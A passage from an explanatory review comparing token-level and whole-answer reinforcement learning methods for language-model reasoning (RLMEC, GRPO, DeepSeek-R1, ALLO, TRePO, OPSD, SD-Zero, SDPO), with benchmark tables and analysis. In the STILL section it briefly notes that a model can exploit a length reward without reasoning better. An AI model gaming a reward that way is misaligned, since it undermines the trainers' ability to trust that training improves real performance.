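Yang and colleagues also had a 30-billion-parameter model write the corrections, and the smaller model then solved 101 problems. In RLMEC, a larger rewriter didn't help a smaller policy model. These results are compatible because a larger model can write better corrections even if its token probabilities poorly match how a smaller model writes.

In another experiment directly relevant to the imitation term, Yang and colleagues varied which parts of a corrected solution the model trained on and counted how many of 235 problems it could then solve.

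| Text used for fine-tuning | Problems solved | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Text before the mistake and the correction | 202 | 7.71% |
| Correction only | 162 | 2.87% |
| Text before the mistake, the correction and the text after it | 111 | 2.31% |

RLMEC trains on the text before the correction, the correction itself and the text after it, and gives the unchanged text on both sides the same reduced weight. These results suggest treating the two sides differently. The text before the mistake is worth learning, because a correction is of little use if the model no longer reaches the point where it applies. Training on the text after the mistake did harm here, and Yang and colleagues argue that copying it narrows what the model will try during later reinforcement learning.

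How far this carries over to RLMEC is uncertain. Their corrections are mostly under 200 tokens, while full solutions average nearly 7,000, so the later text can outweigh the correction. RLMEC's solutions are often a few sentences long, a small $\phi$ reduces the weight of the later text, and RLMEC has no later exploratory phase that the copying could harm.

Yang and colleagues used four sets of olympiad-style problems for the final comparison. The scores for the 40 problems they used from IMO-AnswerBench and for the November 2025 HMMT competition are average success rates. The scores for AMO-Bench and Apex Shortlist are the percentage of problems solved at least once in eight attempts.

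| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | HMMT | AMO-Bench | Apex Shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.68 | 41.61 | 26.24 | 20.79 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 23.46 | 46.46 | 35.21 | 22.72 |
| Imitating reference solutions, then reinforcement learning | 11.56 | 27.45 | 25.19 | 20.51 |
| Imitating whole rewrites, then reinforcement learning | 15.53 | 38.65 | 36.72 | 23.93 |
| Imitating one-step corrections, then reinforcement learning | 25.62 | 49.77 | 36.16 | 28.22 |

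The results support small corrections fairly strongly. They beat whole rewrites on three of the four benchmarks, by about 10 points on IMO-AnswerBench and 11 on HMMT, and lost by half a point on AMO-Bench. Training the model to imitate the reference solutions made it slightly worse on three benchmarks and far worse on HMMT. Yang and colleagues found that, of the texts they compared, the untrained model gave the highest probability to those with one-step corrections and the lowest to the reference solutions. This fits the reason Guo and colleagues gave for keeping FIGA's revisions close to the model's own text.

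The advantage over reinforcement learning alone is smaller, between 0.95 and 5.50 points. On IMO-AnswerBench, reinforcement learning alone raised the score by 11.78 points, and the advantage over it is 2.16 points, less than one problem out of 40.

This is nearly the opposite of the RLMEC ablation, where imitation brought most of the gain and reinforcement learning added little. The models and problems differ too much for a direct comparison, and the reinforcement learning was also different. Yang and colleagues trained for 400 steps on answers that the model sampled as it learned, whereas RLMEC made one pass over solutions written before training began. The small contribution of rewards in RLMEC may therefore be due as much to the use of prewritten solutions as to the rewards themselves.

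## Did token-level rewards beat whole-answer rewards?

RLMEC had the highest average score in all four main comparisons that Chen and colleagues published in 2024. Much of its lead came from corrections that the whole-answer methods never received, and whole-answer rewards have since worked far better than they did in those comparisons.

### The 2024 comparison

Chen and colleagues trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, all built on Llama 2, and tested them on four question-answering sets and four mathematics sets. The training data included other questions from ECQA, QASC (school science), GSM8k and MATH (competition problems), but none from OpenbookQA or ARC-Easy (both also science), SVAMP (simple word problems) or the mathematics part of MMLU.

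The experiments compared RLMEC with other ways of continuing to train the same starting model, including more supervised fine-tuning, four versions of RFT, PPO, FIGA and direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Two of the RFT versions also trained on corrected solutions, written by Claude 2 in one case and by RLMEC's own rewriter in the other. The table gives average accuracy over four test sets.

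| Training | 7B, question answering | 7B, mathematics | 13B, question answering | 13B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.89 | 36.95 | 64.70 | 41.04 |
| Plain PPO | 55.69 | 35.78 | 64.61 | 40.86 |
| PPO with a critic | 58.58 | 36.36 | – | – |
| RFT with the rewriter's corrections | 60.85 | 38.12 | 66.30 | 42.96 |
| Best rival | 60.85 | 38.12 | 66.43 | 43.13 |
| RLMEC | 62.12 | 38.23 | 68.61 | 44.31 |

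Among the competing methods with 7B models, RFT with the rewriter's corrections had the highest averages in both question answering and mathematics. With 13B models, DPO was the best competing method in question answering, and RFT with Claude 2's corrections was the best in mathematics.

Plain PPO is the natural whole-answer counterpart to RLMEC, and it ended below its starting model in all four averages. The drop is negligible for the 13B models. For 7B question answering it is 3.20 points, with accuracy on OpenbookQA falling from 52.00 to 43.40. Because PPO made the models worse here, RLMEC's advantage over it is weak evidence about whole-answer rewards in general. Poor settings may have caused the drop, since Chen and colleagues give one learning rate and a single pass over the data for all tasks, and describe no separate tuning for PPO.

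PPO also had less to learn from, because it was trained without the rewriter's corrections. RFT with those corrections is a fairer comparison, since it had the corrections but no token-level rewards. Averaged over the four columns, RLMEC scores 4.1 points higher than plain PPO and 1.3 points higher than this version of RFT, so its lead is about 70% smaller when the other method also uses the corrections.

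Compared with RFT on the rewriter's corrections, the 13B RLMEC model got 141 more of 5,996 question-answering items right and 53 more of 8,293 mathematics problems. The 7B model got 74 more question-answering items right but one fewer mathematics problem. Its mathematics average is still 0.11 points higher because the average gives every test set equal weight, and RLMEC did better on the smaller sets.

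The leads in question answering are too large to be explained by chance in which questions the tests contained. Chance variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because Chen and colleagues report a single figure for each method, without repeated runs or error bars. Token-level rewards also can't account for the whole lead, since most of RLMEC's improvement in the ablation came from the imitation term.

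Among the other methods, assigning credit more finely did not consistently give better results. FIGA works token by token and had the lowest question-answering average of any trained model at both sizes. DPO compares whole answers and came second to RLMEC in 13B question answering, but in mathematics it scored 24.49 (7B) and 30.11 (13B), far below the starting models. Chen and colleagues attribute the low mathematics scores to the poor quality of the answer pairs.

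The paper also argues that RLMEC avoids overfitting, because it improved scores on every unfamiliar test set while further supervised fine-tuning lowered the 7B model's scores on OpenbookQA and SVAMP. Those two drops were 2 questions out of 500 and 6 out of 1,000. RLMEC did generalize well, gaining an average of 3.6 points on unfamiliar sets and 2.2 on familiar ones. But RFT with the rewriter's corrections also improved scores on every unfamiliar set at both model sizes, so this benefit doesn't require token-level rewards.

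During question-answering training, the 7B model's accuracy on the training questions rose faster with RLMEC than with RFT or DPO, and the RLMEC model had almost fitted the training set after about 120 updates. This supports the claim that RLMEC learns quickly, although the comparison leaves out PPO. Chen and colleagues also counted the steps between the first mistake in a solution and the final answer. This number fell after RLMEC training, which they took as a sign that the model had learned to avoid early mistakes. A model that wrote shorter solutions would produce the same pattern, so the result means little without the solutions' lengths.

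### From right answers to preferred answers

All eight test sets measure whether an answer is correct. Chen and colleagues present reinforcement learning as a way to reduce both errors and harmful outputs, but they didn't measure harmfulness. They leave human preferences and hallucination (false statements presented as fact) to future work.

In June 2024, RLMEC's lead authors turned to preference alignment in *Not Everything is All You Need* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues). The paper introduced ALLO, which trains a small model to imitate GPT-4's minimal revisions of poor responses. ALLO then marks a token as a problem if the small model gives it a probability below a threshold, and ignores it otherwise.

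The first stage of training lowers the probability of the marked tokens. The second applies DPO but skips the tokens in the worse response whose probability has risen most since training began, because they are thought to add noise. Both stages update only a small share of the model's parameters, those that changed most in a trial run.

In the preference test, GPT-3.5 compared each trained 7B model's responses with those of the starting model. It chose ALLO's responses 65.3% of the time on average, compared with 61.1% for DPO and 63.7% for the best rival. Plain PPO scored 48.5%, again worse than no further training. Without its first stage, the only one that uses the revising model, ALLO still scored 64.1%. The minimal-edit signal therefore added only 1.2 percentage points, and most of ALLO's advantage over DPO had other sources. The experiment doesn't show whether people would make the same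 choices as GPT-3.5, and the ALLO paper again leaves hallucination and harmlessness for later work.

### Checking only the final answer

Reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check has since become a standard way to train reasoning models, as Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*. The usual algorithm is GRPO, whose standard form also scales each answer's credit by the spread of rewards in its group of $G$ answers:

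$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

If two of eight answers to a question are right, and right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each token in a right answer +1.73 and each token in a wrong one −0.58. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that question.

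*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known result. DeepSeek applied GRPO to a base model without supervised fine-tuning first. Simple rules rewarded a correct final answer in the required format, and nothing scored the reasoning before it. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to write longer answers in which it checked its work and tried alternatives.

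This is strong evidence against the view that one reward per answer is too coarse for complex reasoning. But DeepSeek's researchers report no comparison that shows whether a token-level reward would have reached the same accuracy with less computing.

Zhipeng Chen and Zhao later moved to whole-answer rewards themselves. In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, the third report from the STILL project, Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They could use 90,000 questions without worked solutions because a program could check the answers. They also tried rewarding longer answers and particular reasoning actions, but those rewards also applied to the whole answer. They warn that a model can exploit a length reward without reasoning any better.

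Two of their findings are relevant to the 2024 results. Sampling 64 answers per question worked better than sampling 8, as one would expect if noise is the main weakness of whole-answer rewards. Training on answers from the current model also worked better than reusing answers from an earlier version, and they call this choice crucial. The second finding strengthens the suspicion that prewritten solutions held back RLMEC's reward term.

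### Why a single reward can be enough

*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason for this success. Suppose each token $j$ has a true but unknown reward $\rho_j$, and the whole answer's reward is their sum, $R=\rho_1+\dots+\rho_n$. (The theorem also allows later rewards to count for less.) A token can influence only its own reward and those that follow, so its ideal weight is $\rho_j+\dots+\rho_n$. A whole-answer reward also includes the rewards of earlier tokens, $\rho_1+\dots+\rho_{j-1}$.

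That extra amount is already fixed when the model draws token $j$. Call it $c$. Averaged over all the tokens $t$ the model might draw next, its effect on the update is

$$\sum_t P_\theta(t)\,c\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(t)=c\,\nabla_\theta\sum_t P_\theta(t)=c\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so pushing all the options equally has no net effect. On average, the single reward therefore moves the model in the same direction as the true token rewards would.

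In the waiter problem, suppose the faulty 3 has a true reward of −1 and every other token has 0. A whole-answer reward also gives −1 to the words after the 3, although they didn't cause the error. But any other words the model might have written after that 3 would have received the same −1, so over many samples the effects of these penalties cancel out. The penalty on the 3 remains because a minus sign in its place would have avoided the −1.

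The theorem is correct but narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it concerns the average update and assumes that the samples come from the current model. He and colleagues acknowledge that a single sample has a clear margin of error and that precise token-level rewards may improve training in practice. Token-level rewards could still help by reducing noise, which is the more defensible argument for RLMEC.

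However, the total of RLMEC's token-level rewards depends on how many tokens are doubtful, not just on whether the answer is correct. A wrong solution with one doubtful token gets a total of −0.1, while a wrong solution with ten gets −1. RLMEC therefore does more than reduce the noise in whole-answer rewards, because it changes what the model learns to do as well as how fast it learns. That can help if the rewriter's judgements are good, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

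He and colleagues also show how to get token-level credit from whole-answer rewards alone. Their algorithm, TRePO, samples several completions from points along an answer. The credit for a stretch of text is the average reward of completions that start after it, minus the average for those that start before it. Unlike RLMEC, this would penalize a risky opening such as "12-15=", but the extra sampling takes a lot of compute.

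### Token-level signals from the model itself

In 2026, several groups returned to token-level training with a simpler source of feedback, a copy of the model itself. In this method, called self-distillation, the copy receives extra information about the question, and the model learns to match the copy's token probabilities.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) call their version on-policy self-distillation (OPSD) in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*. The copy sees the reference solution, while the model being trained sees only the question and writes its own answer. Training moves the model's next-token probabilities towards the copy's at every position in that answer. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics competitions for three sizes of the open model Qwen3.

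| | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.1 | 61.2 | 61.8 |
| GRPO, best result within 500 updates | 37.7 | 62.7 | 64.0 |
| OPSD, after 100 updates | 42.5 | 61.4 | 63.4 |
| OPSD, best result within 100 updates | 43.4 | 63.6 | 64.8 |

OPSD clearly won with the smallest model. With the larger ones, the winner depends on whether one uses OPSD's best result or its result after 100 updates. OPSD's reduction in sampling is more impressive. It sampled one answer of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, whereas GRPO sampled eight of up to 16,000 each. More than half of GRPO's batches for the smallest model also gave no signal within 100 updates, because the answers in each group had equal rewards. A token-level signal can still teach the model something when those rewards are equal.

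*Self-Distillation Zero* (SD-Zero; He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) needs no reference solution. It first fine-tunes a model on about 6,000 of the model's own successful revisions. A frozen copy of this model then receives each new attempt, labelled right or wrong, and the copy's token probabilities guide the training. Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 49.8 on eight mathematics and coding benchmarks before training, 60.3 after SD-Zero, and 53.1 after an improved variant of GRPO with the same questions and a matched sampling budget.

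Across 200 wrong answers, most of SD-Zero's signal fell on a small fraction of the tokens, while across 200 right answers it was spread much more evenly. RLMEC's rewards are meant to have this pattern, and SD-Zero achieved it without corrections from a stronger model.

The score is weaker evidence for token-level training than it looks, because 7.8 of the 10.5 points gained came from fine-tuning on revisions, which had already raised the average to 57.6. That share is close to the imitation term's share in RLMEC. GRPO also made only one pass over the questions, and the researchers acknowledge that more passes might help it.

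Adhinarta and colleagues re-examined this line of work in October 2026 and viewed it much less favourably. Their main target was SDPO, introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). SDPO's copy of the model sees feedback such as error messages and, if there is one, a successful answer from the same batch. In one example from the SDPO paper, a program used a Python set where the order of the elements mattered. The copy's probabilities favoured replacing "set" with "dict", which keeps the order, whereas GRPO would have penalized every token equally.

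SDPO's reported coding gains came from tests on the same problems it had trained on, with some test cases held back. Adhinarta and colleagues split the problems into two halves, trained on one half for 200 updates and ran each experiment four times. The table shows accuracy changes in percentage points.

| Model | SDPO, training problems | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
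| Qwen3-8B | +23.1 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +22.5 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +18.3 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO learned the training problems quickly but didn't get better at programming in general. Similarly, training Qwen3-8B on one science subject with SDPO lowered its average accuracy in the other areas tested by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it slightly. These results are a reason to be cautious about how quickly RLMEC fitted its training set, although it did improve on unfamiliar tests.

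OPSD's gains held up better, but the reference solution contributed little to them. With Qwen3-8B, the average was 65.0 when the copy was given the right reference solution, 65.3 when it was given none, and 65.1 when it was given the solution to a different problem. Adhinarta and colleagues conclude that the model mainly learned to imitate the copy's longer style of reasoning.

The researchers also compared the direction of each method's updates with the direction that would raise the reward on new problems. The self-distillation updates hardly varied between runs, whereas GRPO's varied a lot. But on the Qwen3 models, every version of OPSD pointed away from the better direction, while GRPO in its matching mode pointed towards it. A token-level signal can therefore remove the noise and still be wrong on average. The test is limited because the researchers used GRPO itself to estimate the better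 direction and measured it only at the start of training. OPSD also raised accuracy even though its updates pointed away from that direction.

None of these experiments tests RLMEC directly, because the methods differ in what produces the token-level signal and in how the model uses it.

| Method | Source of the signal | Extra information it receives | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
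| RLMEC | Rewriter trained on Claude 2's minimal corrections | Reference solution and the full attempt | Rewards for its own tokens, and corrected solutions |
| OPSD | Copy of the untrained model | Reference solution | The copy's token probabilities |
| SDPO | Copy of the model | A successful answer and feedback | The copy's token probabilities |
| SD-Zero | Copy trained on its own revisions | The full attempt and a right-or-wrong mark | The copy's token probabilities |

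RLMEC's training on minimal corrections could make its signal more accurate than that of an untrained copy. SD-Zero gives some support for this, since its token-level stage barely helped when the researchers skipped the training on revisions. But RLMEC, like OPSD and SDPO, has the weakness that each token's signal ignores what the token leads to later. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that this weakness can make OPSD and SDPO settle on a strictly worse policy, even in a problem with only two steps. The proof doesn't cover RLMEC's objective.
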